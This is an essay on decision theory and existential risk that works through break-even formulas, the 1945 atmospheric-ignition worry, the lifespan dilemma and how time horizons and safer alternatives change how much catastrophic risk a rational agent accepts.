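# When accepting a high existential risk is rational

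## The choice and how expected utility compares the options

Some choices offer a large gain and a real chance of destroying humanity or its prospects. For example, a new technology might cure most diseases and make everyone rich, but it might also kill everyone. The simplest such choice has two options. The high-risk option leads either to an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential for a good future) or to a better future than the low-risk option offers. The low-risk option carries little or no chance of catastrophe and leads to a more ordinary future. Doing nothing counts as a low-risk option where it is safe. How high can the chance of catastrophe be before someone who cares about the long run ought to refuse the high-risk option?

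Decision theory studies how agents should choose when they are unsure what their actions will lead to. Its standard method is to compare the options by their expected utility.

### Utility and expected utility

The utility of an outcome is a number that represents how good the outcome is, or how strongly someone prefers it to others. Most acts have several possible outcomes. To find the expected utility of an act $A$, multiply the utility $U(o)$ of each outcome by the probability $P_A(o)$ that the act leads to it, and add up the results:

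$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it has a utility of 5 in any weather, while leaving it at home has a utility of 0 in the rain and 10 in the dry. Leaving it therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so carrying it is better. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for staying dry without it, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would be better, by 4.4 to 4. Choosing between gambles therefore requires knowing how much someone prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order in which they rank them.

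Bentham, Mill and the other classical utilitarians took utility to be an amount of pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists today derive utilities, and the distances between them, from preferences, including preferences between gambles. If someone is indifferent between a quiet evening at home and a coin toss that decides between a party and a trip to the dentist, the evening at home lies exactly halfway between the other two in utility. These preferences need not be selfish. People can prefer outcomes in which others do well, and their utilities will reflect that.

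The phrase "1% more utility" is misleading because most people hear it as 1% more pleasure or 1% more money, and it would be mad to risk the world for either. Utility is not proportional to money, as Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738. A lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing pays 10,000 ducats on average. A rich man can sensibly buy it for 9,000 ducats but a pauper cannot, because each further ducat matters less the more one already has.

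The same effect matters a great deal when human survival is at stake. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles I. Jones weighs the extra consumption that AI might deliver against a chance of extinction. In his models with logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the gains can justify a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. He then raises the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, to 2 or more. At 2, each doubling adds only half as much utility as the one before, so utility approaches a ceiling. In these models, the same gain in consumption justifies a much smaller risk of extinction because it adds less utility.

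The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends. The theory has rivals, some of which allow a stronger aversion to risk.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, distinguished endurable risks from terminal ones in *Existential Risks* (2002). People recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to live with it. A terminal disaster kills its victims or cripples them for good. For a single person, death and a lifetime in prison are both terminal. An existential risk is a terminal risk to the whole of humanity. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) gives what is probably the most cited definition, which is a risk that threatens either to end intelligent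 life that originated on Earth too early or to cause the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

Extinction is only one of the four classes he describes. Humanity might survive but stagnate forever, far below the level of technology it could have reached. It might reach that level in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. Or it might reach it in good shape and later ruin its prospects.

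Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, use an example to show why extinction alone is too narrow a test. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. Thousands of years later a supervolcano erupts, harvests fail for decades, and the last people die. The volcano causes the extinction, but the regime had already done most of the damage by taking away any prospect of a good future.

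If the regime instead leaves a slight chance of escape, it is unclear whether humanity's potential is gone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) reaches a similar definition and suggests that "a large fraction" might reasonably mean 90% or 50%. She also illustrates a problem with it, using the case of a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures all of them, and dies. With enough victims, this would reduce expected value as much as extinction would, even though the world returns to normal by 2200. Greaves notes that requiring the loss to be permanent could exclude such cases, since the cases that worry people in practice all make the whole future worse.

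### The break-even risk

Let the utility of catastrophe be 0. Let $V_R$ be the value of the future if someone takes the high-risk option and humanity survives, and let $V_S$ be the expected value of the future if they refuse. Both values cover all of the future that the decision-maker counts, so an improvement that lasts a year adds very little to $V_R$ if that future is long. $V_S$ is an expectation because, after a refusal, other disasters may strike and a safer version of the option may become available.

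If the probability of catastrophe is $p$, the high-risk option has an expected utility of $p \times 0 + (1-p)V_R$. It beats refusal when $(1-p)V_R > V_S$. For positive $V_R$, that is the same as

$$p < 1 - \frac{V_S}{V_R}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the two options are equally good.

If the safe future is worth 100 and the high-risk option would double that to 200, the break-even risk is 1 − 100/200, or 50%. If the high-risk option would raise the value by only 1%, to 101, the break-even risk is 1 − 100/101 = 1/101, or about 0.99%. This is slightly below 1% because the agent risks losing 100 to gain 1, and so needs odds of survival of at least 100 to 1. A future worth a hundred times the safe one would justify a risk of up to 99%.

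On the preference reading of utility, it is close to a matter of definition that a rational agent would accept a 0.9% chance of the end of the world for a 1% improvement. An improvement is worth 1% of the distance between catastrophe and the safe future because the agent would accept just under a 1% chance of catastrophe to get it. Many people would refuse the gamble and conclude that the theory must be wrong. But someone who refuses it for, say, a slightly richer world has shown that the richer world is worth less than 1% of that distance to them. The dispute is then about whether any real benefit is as large as the example supposes. On Bentham's reading, the result needs more argument, because an amount of pleasure doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of gambles. Somebody has to explain why a rational agent should trade pleasure against risk at exactly this rate.

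The formula can also start from a known risk and calculate how valuable the future must be to justify avoiding that risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) applies it to scientific progress in general, which improves health and raises incomes but may also bring technologies that could wipe out humanity. Forecasts by superforecasters, people with outstanding prediction records, imply an extinction risk of about 1 in 625,000 a year once the dangerous period begins. At that risk, pausing science for a year is worthwhile only if everything after the present era is worth at least 19,000 to 90,000 years of life for the world's current population. Domain experts' forecasts imply a risk of 1 in 4,375 a year, which lowers the threshold to roughly 100 to 500 years.

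### Moving the zero

Catastrophe can be assigned a utility of 0 because the zero point of a utility scale is a convention, like the zero on a Celsius thermometer. Adding the same number to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change how expected utility ranks the options. Percentages do depend on the zero, however. Water at 20 °C is not twice as hot as water at 10 °C, and likewise "twice as good" has no meaning until a zero point is chosen. Greaves chooses the same zero point when she equates the value of humanity's future with what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

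An existential catastrophe need not be extinction, though, and some catastrophes could be worse. Keep extinction at 0 and write $V_C$ for the value of whatever the catastrophe turns out to be. The break-even risk becomes

$$\frac{V_R - V_S}{V_R - V_C}$$

With a safe future worth 100, it takes these values:

| Value of the catastrophe | Break-even risk if survival is worth 200 | Break-even risk if survival is worth 101 |
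|---|---|---|
| 20 (a stunted future, still better than none) | 55.6% | 1.23% |
| 0 (extinction) | 50% | 0.99% |
| −100 (as bad as the safe future is good) | 33.3% | 0.50% |
| −900 | 9.1% | 0.10% |

So anyone who fears that the high-risk option could end in endless misery should accept much less risk than someone who fears only extinction.

The break-even risk also depends on what refusal leads to. Suppose refusal would bring a permanent tyranny under which most lives are wretched, so that $V_S$ is −50, while surviving the gamble would bring a future worth 100. If the catastrophe is extinction, the formula gives a break-even risk of 150%. No probability is that high, so the agent should take the gamble at any odds and would prefer even certain extinction to refusing. If the gamble might instead end in something worse than the tyranny, say at −200, the break-even risk falls to 50%.

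Ethicists disagree about how bad extinction is and whether any future would be worse. As Greaves points out, extinction looks enormously bad if the goodness of the world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. It looks less bad, or not bad at all, on some views that prioritize preventing suffering far above creating happiness.

### Whose future counts

$V_R$ and $V_S$ also depend on which people the decision-maker counts. The decision-maker can consider only how outcomes affect people who already exist (a person-affecting standard), or all the value the outcomes contain, including the lives of people not yet conceived (an impersonal standard). The two standards can give very different break-even risks on the same facts.

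Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, applies the person-affecting standard to the launch of AI far more capable than humans. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability $p$ then raises life expectancy as long as $(1-p) \times 1{,}400 > 40$, which holds for any risk below about 97%. (If the medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.)

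He leaves the impersonal answer for later work, but figures in his 2013 article allow a rough estimate. A billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, a total of a billion billion years of life. If refusing to launch leaves this future intact, and launching benefits only the eight billion or so people now alive, each of them gains 1,360 years, or about 11 trillion years in all. That increases the total by roughly one part in 90,000, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 0.001%.

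Both suppositions could be wrong. If superintelligence would also make later generations better off, $V_R$ rises on the impersonal standard as well, and if the world without it is dangerous, $V_S$ falls. But the gap is so wide that people who agree on every fact about a technology can still disagree completely about whether to build it. Purely selfish agents give weight to even less of the future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* puts the risk from artificial general intelligence that humanity as a whole could rationally accept at perhaps a few percent, and warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to gamble more.

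People who accept this arithmetic still draw different conclusions from it. Some hold that a rational agent should accept any risk short of certain catastrophe if the gain in utility is large enough to offset it. Others hold that low-risk options are better unless refusing would permanently and substantially lower the value of the future, because a temporary loss matters little compared with everything that comes after it. A third group would minimise existential risk before pursuing any other benefit, because they consider the future at stake vastly larger than anything else an altruist could gain. Still others deny that a safe option exists, since refusing leaves people to die of age and disease and civilisation exposed to other dangers.

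## The view that a matching gain justifies any risk

The break-even formula allows any risk short of certain catastrophe if the gain is large enough. Someone might accept this for one gamble and still worry about a long series of them. Every gamble in the series can be worth taking, even though the series almost certainly ends in catastrophe.

### One gamble a century

In July 1945 the Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb. Its physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and burn the whole planet. Suppose they put the chance at 3 in a million, a figure whose origin is disputed. Was it rational to go ahead?

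Take a decision-maker with about 30 years left to live. Igniting the atmosphere would cost them those 30 years, and so would dying in the war. A 3-in-a-million risk of losing 30 years costs 47 minutes of expected life. If the bomb lowered the decision-maker's own chance of dying in the war by as little as 1 in 100,000, it would save them more than two and a half hours. Defeat might also mean living under an occupying power, which strengthens the case for the test. On these terms the decision is easy. (The real stakes in July were lower, because Germany had surrendered two months earlier and Japan was in no position to occupy the United States. The calculation fits the start of the project better than the test.)

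The argument applies to any benefit that is large enough compared with the risk, whether or not a war is involved. People accept some risk of climate disaster in return for a more comfortable life, and societies pay for physics research although a physicist might one day discover a way to destroy the Earth. Even the 0.99% break-even risk for a 1% gain is thousands of times higher than the supposed risk of the bomb test.

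Now suppose that somebody takes a gamble like the bomb test once a century, each time with a probability $p$ of ending all life. The expected number of centuries until the catastrophe is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = \frac{1}{p}$$

With $p$ at 3 in a million, the expected survival time is 333,333 centuries, or about 33.3 million years. That is only a thirtieth of the billion years that Bostrom's estimate allows for human life on Earth. If agents accepted the full break-even risk for a 1% gain every century, the expected survival time would be 10,100 years.

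The time to catastrophe would be shorter still if dangerous choices arose more often as technology sped up. If the pace of events doubled every hundred years, 33.3 million years' worth of events at today's pace would fit into about the next 1,800 years. If it doubled every two years, they would fit into about 47. These two figures deserve little weight, since no process doubles forever, but even without any speedup, a steady risk, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe.

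This is a prediction about what agents will do if each maximises expected utility, not a recommendation of extinction. Better reasoning would not prevent the outcome, because each agent was already reasoning correctly by that standard. This gives some people a reason to doubt the standard, since a rule may be wrong if agents who follow it without error end up destroying everything they value.

### A game that is always worth playing

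A card game illustrates the problem. A being who always keeps its word has an infinite deck. Half of the cards carry a star, a tenth carry a skull, and the rest are blank. Each star drawn doubles the player's utility for the rest of their life, and drawing a skull kills them. The player can stop drawing at any time.

If death has a utility of 0, each draw multiplies the player's expected utility by 0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.4. This is true of every draw, so a player who maximises expected utility always has a reason to draw another card.

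| Cards drawn | Chance of being alive | Expected utility, starting from 1 | Average utility of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 35% | 29 | 83 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 20 million | 3.9 billion |
| 100 | 0.003% | 410 trillion | 15 billion billion |

After 50 cards, only about one player in 194 is still alive, and that player's enormous utility accounts for all of the expected value.

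The player also can't use the rule to decide when to stop. Planning to draw 51 cards is better than planning to draw 50, 52 is better than 51, and so on for every finite number. But a player who never stops will almost certainly die without enjoying any of the prizes, so that plan is worse than any finite one. A player can avoid this result by committing in advance to some large number of cards, but expected utility gives no reason to choose that number over the next one up.

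Whether it is rational to play depends largely on what a star doubles. On the preference reading of utility, the being can truthfully promise to double a player's utility only if the player already wants the doubled life enough to accept an even chance of death for it. Many people can't imagine a life so good that they would accept those odds, so the being can't truthfully promise them a star. On Bentham's reading, the promise makes sense for everyone, but a player can reasonably refuse the offer.

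A ceiling on utility would also limit the total risk a player accepts. Suppose their present life is worth a tenth of the best life possible, and they accept a gamble only if it doesn't lower their expected utility. Since survival can never be worth more than ten times what they have now, they could accept a series of gambles with a total risk of death as high as 90%, but no higher.

### Why losing doesn't average out

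A common defence of expected utility is that agents who maximize it do well in the long run. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* gives a counterexample to this defence. A gambler who values only money starts with £1 and may bet everything on each toss of a fair coin. Heads returns three times the stake, and tails returns nothing. Each bet raises the gambler's expected wealth by half, so the gambler always accepts and is almost certain to lose everything eventually. After ten tosses, the gambler has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having £59,049 and otherwise has nothing.

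The same essay finds that the defence does work when, roughly, the outcomes of different decisions are independent, no single decision outweighs all the others, and earlier choices don't determine which decisions the agent faces later. Good and bad luck then tend to cancel out, and the agent's total ends up close to the sum of the expected utilities. Existential gambles break the third condition completely, because humanity can make no more decisions if it goes extinct, and they usually break the second. An argument from long-run success therefore can't show that humanity should accept them.

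Maximizing expected utility can be right even when it means taking a gamble that will probably fail. *On expected utility, part 2* defends this claim, and one case under discussion is a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The gamble saves ten people in expectation. One commenter says that in an emergency they might still save the one, because they wouldn't trust the 1% figure, but that the gamble looks much better when they imagine really knowing it.

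Part of the gamble's appeal is that everyone at risk should want the rescuer to take it. If the rescuer would otherwise pick one of the 1,000 at random, the gamble raises each person's chance of living from 0.1% to 1%. Rescuers who took a thousand such gambles would also save about 10,000 people, compared with 1,000 if they made the safe choice each time. Neither point applies easily to existential gambles. Many of the people who would lose their future get no share of the prize, and humanity can't repeat a gamble after losing it.

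The problem remains when the prize is public rather than private. *The train to crazy town* describes a case by the philosopher Thomas Hurka in which pressing a button has a 51% chance of creating a new world and doubling the total utility in existence, and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Each press multiplies expected utility by 1.02, so a utilitarian who wants the largest expected total should press, and by the same reasoning should press again. After ten presses, the expected total has risen by only 22%, and the chance that anything still exists is about 1 in 840.

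Accepting a series of small risks can lead to the same result. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, the devil visits someone in the last year of their life and offers them ten happy years with a probability of 99.9%, and immediate death otherwise. After they accept, he offers a hundred years at a probability 0.1% lower, then keeps offering ten times as many years for each further small cut in the probability. After some 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving. Almost everyone would accept the first trade, but hardly anyone would choose the final gamble if he offered it at the start.

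The lifespan dilemma, which Eliezer Yudkowsky devised from an argument by Wei Dai, has the same structure on a larger scale. *Lifespan Dilemma*, a wiki article by steven0461 and Yudkowsky, describes an agent who will probably live for, say, 10^(10^10) years, and who can exchange this for near-certain death with perhaps a 1-in-10^1000 chance of living unimaginably longer. Most people would refuse, but a long series of small trades, each of which looks attractive, leads to the same outcome. If each trade removes one millionth of the agent's remaining chance of survival, about 2.3 billion trades reduce that chance from 80% to 1 in 10^1000.

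Rejecting expected utility theory isn't enough to solve this. Beckstead and Thomas show that similar problems affect any reckless theory, meaning one under which we should give up a safe and good prospect for a tiny chance of something sufficiently better. The alternative is a timid theory, under which we should sometimes refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Anyone who objects to the last trade with the devil therefore has to refuse one of the earlier trades, each of which seems obviously good.

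### What might end the gambles

In the card game the share of skulls never changes. In the real world it might. Write $p_n$ for the risk in century $n$, with none of the risks equal to 1. The chance of surviving every century is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-p_n)$$

and this is above zero exactly when the risks add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 3 in a million and halves every century, the total never exceeds 6 in a million and humanity very probably survives all of the gambles. So the prediction of certain extinction rests on a claim about technology, which is that the danger never falls fast enough for the total to stay finite.

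Settling other planets is one way to lower existential risk. Suppose each of two planets faces a 3-in-a-million risk per century. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same century is 9 in a trillion. But a disease might travel between the planets by ship, and an attack on one might provoke an attack on the other. If one disaster in a thousand spread, the chance of losing both would rise to about 6 in a billion, which is several hundred times higher but still far below the risk to a single planet.

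The danger would stay constant as life spreads across many star systems only if the reach of weapons grew as quickly as the settlements. Pessimists imagine people making stars explode or releasing the energy of the black hole at the centre of the galaxy. Known physics offers no way to release that energy, and the distances between stars protect against most other weapons. The pessimists can reply that people who had only lived on one island would not have imagined destroying the Earth either. This is a reason to doubt any confident forecast, including the pessimists' own forecast that weapons will keep pace with settlement.

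Better defences are easier to achieve than they first appear, but they also offer less protection. A defence could hold existential risk to one in a million per century without being extremely reliable, because it only has to work when a disaster happens. If the risk were 3 in a million per century, a defence that failed a third of the time would cut it to 1 in a million. This would extend the expected survival time to 100 million years, but surviving indefinitely would require defences that keep improving.

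The number of technologies that could destroy the world may also be finite. If there are a hundred, and humanity takes a 3-in-a-million risk once with each, the total risk is about 0.03%. The gambles would end when there was nothing new to discover, provided that the old technologies became safe. Nobody knows whether the number is finite, so we can conclude only that extinction may be inevitable. New technologies can also make later gambles safer. Nuclear physics led to the bomb, but nuclear energy might also power ships that take people to other planets.

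Ending war would remove the gambles that people take to defeat each other, but not the ones they take for comfort or curiosity. A single world power could forbid those as well, but it would be hard to undo if it turned out badly, so creating one is itself a gamble with the whole future.

Someone who refuses every gamble may not be safe either. Declining to build a weapon doesn't stop an enemy from building it, and a new technology that could cause one disaster might prevent another. In such cases refusal has a risk of its own, and the agent has to compare the two. A reluctance to cause a catastrophe by acting, when doing nothing is more dangerous, is a form of omission bias. (There is often a middle course too, because an agent can usually stake less than everything.)

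### The decision-maker's horizon

The wartime calculation favoured the test so clearly because it counted only about 30 years of one person's life. How would the calculation change if the decision-maker expected to live for a million years?

A longer lifespan might not change the acceptable risk at all when the choice is between the bomb and defeat. Someone with a million years ahead of them loses all of those years whether the atmosphere ignites or the enemy kills them, so the length of life cancels out. Lifespan matters a great deal for smaller benefits. A 1% improvement that lasts 30 years has a break-even risk of 0.99% for someone with 30 years to live. For someone with a million years to live, it adds only 3 parts in 10 million to the value of their life, so their break-even risk is about 3 in 10 million. Long-lived people would therefore be much more careful about risking their lives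 for temporary comforts, but not for gains that last as long as they do. Some gains even grow over time; Newton's law of gravity, for example, is more useful now than it was in the seventeenth century.

Discounting can shorten the horizon again. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an endless life counts for about as much as 20 undiscounted years. People give two reasons for discounting their own future. The first is that distant consequences are uncertain, but an agent should account for this by lowering the probability of the benefit, and then has no need to discount it as well. The second is that a person who changes over thousands of years may end up with little connection to the one who made the choice. Someone may care less about their own later self for this reason, but it gives them no reason to ignore other people.

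Most people care about others, at least about their children and grandchildren, so the 30-year horizon was too short even for the wartime decision-makers. Sceptics answer that this concern is limited in practice, as large public debts suggest. That objection is more plausible than their claim that evolution favours the selfish, which is mistaken. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more surviving descendants, and parents who protect their children's future often leave more.

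Suppose someone gives full weight to their own life and to one other person's, and 1% less weight to each further person than to the one before. Everyone else together then counts for no more than 100 people, however many there are. This person would give up their own life to save everyone else only if the chance of success were above about 1%, which many would call reasonable. But they would also accept a roughly 1 in 10,000 risk of killing everyone for a gain worth 1% of their own life.

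Altruism lowers the acceptable risk only when the benefit reaches fewer people than the danger does. This is usually the case when one generation gambles with the future of all later ones. But if a gamble would make everyone's life 1% better for as long as humanity lasts, counting more people raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion, and the break-even risk stays at 0.99%.

Suppose each generation accepts a 1-in-101 risk of extinction in return for a 1% gain for itself alone. Counting only its own welfare, each generation that faces the gamble breaks even, since 100/101 × 1.01 = 1. But the hundredth generation gets its 1% only if a hundred gambles have all gone well, so before the first gamble its expected welfare is 37% of what it would be if every generation refused. The expected welfare of all generations, added up over all of time, is 101 times what a single generation would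 have without gambling. If humanity could otherwise have lasted for 1,000 generations, gambling loses about nine tenths of the expected welfare.

The result is different if the gains are permanent and compound. The hundredth generation is then 1.01¹⁰⁰ times as well off if it exists, which exactly offsets its lower chance of existing. The chance of survival still shrinks towards zero, but no generation loses any expected utility.

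The bomb test looks worse when future generations are counted. On Bostrom's estimate of a billion billion years of life still to come on Earth, a 3-in-a-million risk is an expected loss of 3 trillion years. To make up for that, a benefit only to the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 would have to be worth around 1,300 extra years of life each, and no victory could have provided that. The risk could still have been worth taking if defeat would also have made life worse for later generations.

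## The view that low-risk options win unless refusing causes a permanent loss

The world can recover from a lost war, but not from extinction. Some people conclude that an agent with a long future should take a high-risk option only when refusing it would permanently and substantially lower long-run utility. Otherwise it should choose a low-risk option, even if that means very large losses. They add that a low-risk option is almost always available.

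People who take this position accept expected utility theory. They agree that someone who has a single chance to gain 1%, with no later decisions to make, should accept a risk of up to about 1%. But they think such a choice is contrived, because real agents have later decisions to make and can usually stake less than everything they have.

### The disagreement over the bomb test

Critics of the gambles say that the realistic alternative to the bomb in July 1945 was an invasion of Japan, which might have killed several hundred thousand soldiers. A longer war would also have been very expensive. This would have been terrible, but the world would have recovered. For someone who cares about the distant future, avoiding it was not worth a real chance of burning the planet.

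Defenders of the gambles reply that the actual stakes in 1945 don't matter. They only need a possible war in which defeat means conquest and perfectly rational people would go ahead with the test. The critics partly concede this, but say that even in such a war the answer would depend on how far ahead the decision-makers look and on how bad a surrender or a truce would be. A horizon as short as 30 years might justify the test, and so might the prospect of a conquest that condemned everyone to endless misery. The critics fully concede the extreme case, in which defeat would leave the world with no utility at any later time. Defeat would then be as bad as extinction, so the test would be worth the risk at any horizon.

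The two sides disagree about how often such choices come up. The critics doubt that they arise anything like once a century, or that rational enemies would force each other into them. The defenders imagine rerunning history from 1940. If at least one rerun in ten led to a war on those terms, and each century brings one war of that size, the choice arises about once every thousand years. Humanity would then last ten times as long on average as it would with one such gamble a century, but would still die out eventually unless the risk fell.

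The real risk of the test was probably far below 3 in a million. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), the physicists' calculations showed a large margin of safety, because a chain reaction in the air can't sustain itself. The worry returned in the 1970s after an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The physicist Hans Bethe answered that fusion continues only under great pressure, which neither the atmosphere nor the oceans provide. *Nuclear Physics of Alex Zhao's Comment* rejects the popular story that the scientists went ahead without knowing whether everyone would die. Enrico Fermi reportedly offered bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite on the morning of the test, but this is poor evidence of doubt, since anyone could safely bet against ignition at any odds when nobody would be left to collect if they lost.

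So the test was probably never a high-risk option. It is still a useful example if we treat the figure of 3 in a million as hypothetical.

### How much risk a temporary loss justifies

The critics' claim can be derived from the break-even formula. Suppose that the future lasts $T$ years and, if all goes well, each year is worth one unit of utility. $T$ is the expected horizon, meaning the expected remaining length of the future that the decision-maker counts. Refusing the high-risk option lowers utility by a fraction $g$ for $n$ years, after which the world recovers fully. Taking the option and surviving is then worth $V_R = T$, and refusing is worth $V_S = T - gn$. The break-even risk is

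$$1 - \frac{T - gn}{T} = \frac{gn}{T}$$

The highest acceptable risk is the loss from refusing, measured in years' worth of utility, divided by everything that a catastrophe would destroy. If the loss is temporary, doubling the time horizon halves the acceptable risk.

If the loss is permanent, it lasts as long as the future does, so $n = T$ and the break-even risk is $g$. A permanent loss of 30% justifies a risk of up to 30%, whether the decision-maker looks a century or a billion years ahead, because a longer future increases the loss from refusing and the loss from a catastrophe in the same proportion.

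(The fraction $g$ is measured from the better of the two futures. A permanent 1% gain on a safe future of 100 is therefore a loss of 1/101 for anyone who refuses it, which gives the same 0.99% as before.)

If accepting the supposed 3-in-a-million risk prevented 30 years in which the world had no value at all, the gamble would be worth taking only if 30/$T$ were above 3 in a million, which requires a horizon $T$ shorter than 10 million years. A longer war with Japan would have been much less bad. If it had made the whole world 10% worse off for five years, the loss would have been half a year of utility, and the gamble would have been worth taking only for horizons below about 167,000 years.

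The break-even risk for several losses looks like this:

| Loss from refusing | Horizon of 1,000 years | Horizon of 1 million years | Horizon of 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for 5 years | 0.05% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 billion |
| Everything for 30 years | 3% | 0.003% | 3 in 100 million |
| 30% for 1,000 years | 30% | 0.03% | 3 in 10 million |
| 30% permanently | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The word "only" in the critics' claim is therefore too strong. A temporary loss always justifies some risk, although the amount shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The claim works well as a rule of thumb for large risks. To justify a 10% chance of catastrophe, a temporary loss would have to equal a tenth of the future's total value. For a horizon of a million years, that means 100,000 years with no value, and hardly anything people would call temporary is that bad.

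The permanent loss from refusing has to be large only if the existential risk is large. A permanent loss of one-thousandth of the future's value is enough to justify a risk of just under one in a thousand. Whether a loss counts as permanent also depends on the time horizon. A thousand-year tyranny is temporary for someone who counts the next billion years, but permanent for someone who counts only the next thousand.

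People with short horizons will find the critics' rule much too cautious. If the decision-maker counts only people alive today, and they have 40 years left on average, as Bostrom assumes, then losing 30 of those years entirely means losing three quarters of the total value, which justifies a 75% risk. Discounting an endless future at 5% a year gives almost the same answer, because the first 30 years contain about 77% of its value. One reply from defenders of the gambles is that no rational agent could have a horizon as long as the life of the universe. If they are right, temporary losses can justify large risks.

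The derivation also assumes that every year is equally valuable. If life tends to improve, the next few decades are worth less than later ones, and avoiding their loss justifies even less risk than the table shows. A setback might also delay all later progress instead of only spoiling the years it affects. If the future has a fixed end, a delay of $n$ years in effect removes the last $n$ years, which are the best ones, so the loss is larger than the formula implies. It is still small when $n$ is a tiny part of $T$.

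### A long series of temporary gains

Under the previous view, a series of reasonable gambles led to almost certain extinction. A long expected future removes much of this problem. Suppose humanity would have an expected future of a billion years if it faced only background dangers, and once a century it can take a gamble that makes life 1% better for that century. The gain is worth one extra year, so the break-even risk of extinction is about 1 in a billion.

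If humanity took every such gamble at the break-even risk, its expected survival time would fall from a billion years to about 990 million. Each of those years would be about 1% better, so the gains would just make up for the shorter future.

Permanent gains are different, because a lasting 1% improvement justifies a 0.99% risk at any time horizon. If such a gamble arose every century, this rule would allow humanity to take them all, and the expected survival time would be 10,100 years, the same as under the previous view. Anyone who objects to the series of gambles itself, and not just to the small size of the gains, needs a further argument.

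### When nobody knows whether the loss is permanent

The critics' answer about 1945 depends on the claim that the world would have recovered. What if they were only fairly sure of that? Let $q$ be the probability that the loss lasts for ever. The break-even risk becomes

$$qg + (1-q)\frac{gn}{T}$$

Over a long horizon, a temporary loss adds almost nothing to the break-even risk, so nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the loss is permanent. Suppose that defeat would make the world 30% worse, with a 99% chance that the loss lasts 30 years and a 1% chance that it lasts forever. For a horizon of a billion years, the break-even risk is about 0.3%. The possibility of a 30-year loss contributes less than 1 in 100 million.

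This view helps defenders of the gambles more than critics acknowledge. A 1-in-100,000 chance that defeat would lead to a permanent 30% loss is enough to justify a 3-in-a-million risk of burning the planet. Most people would think a victorious Nazi empire was at least that likely to do lasting damage. It is harder to say the same of a longer war against Japan, which was already losing. Much therefore depends on the evidence about which losses the world recovers from.

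### The role of a third option

So far the agent has had two options, but the critics also say that a safer way to get most of the benefit is almost always available. This could affect the break-even risk, which compares the high-risk option with the best alternative, not necessarily with doing nothing.

In the earlier example of a permanent 30% loss, the high-risk option leads to a future worth 100 and refusing it leaves 70, so the break-even risk is 30%. If a safer route recovers nine tenths of the loss, it leads to a future worth 97. The high-risk option can then add only 3, and the break-even risk falls to 3%. In general, a safe alternative that recovers a fraction $r$ of the loss lowers the break-even risk from $g$ to $g(1-r)$.

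The alternative does not have to be perfectly safe. If it had a 1% risk, it would be worth 0.99 × 97, or about 96, and the break-even risk for the high-risk option would be about 4%. The alternative does not have to be available immediately either. If it would recover the whole loss but take a century to develop, the loss would be temporary rather than permanent, and for someone with a horizon of a million years, the break-even risk would drop from 30% to 0.003%.

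An agent who considers only two options can therefore accept a risk ten or even ten thousand times too high. In a war, a third option might be a truce. Both sides should prefer almost any settlement they could recover from to a real chance of destroying the planet, so the critics doubt that rational enemies would often have no option except the gamble.

But an enemy who knows the other side will always accept a temporary loss can keep demanding more. Even if the other side could recover from each concession, a long enough series of them amounts to a permanent loss. An agent offered a truce therefore has to consider what the next demand will be, as well as what it would lose by accepting this one.

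The claim that there is "almost always" a safe alternative is also weaker than it seems. If people made a billion choices a day, they would make about 36 trillion in a century. If all but one of those choices had a safe alternative, people would still face one forced gamble per century, which is all that the argument for eventual extinction assumes. The critics need to show that forced gambles are rare per century, not only as a share of all choices.

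Refusing is also not a low-risk option if somebody else will take the gamble anyway. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition*, a question on the forum LessWrong, puts the reader in the position of a senior Manhattan Project scientist in April 1945 who can influence President Truman. The chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere is small but real. Refusing to test might lead to millions of deaths in the battle for Japan's home islands, or to defeat in a later arms race with the Soviet Union. Either every bomb ignites the air or none does, so a single explosion would settle the question. Without an international agreement, the Soviets would presumably run the test sooner or later.

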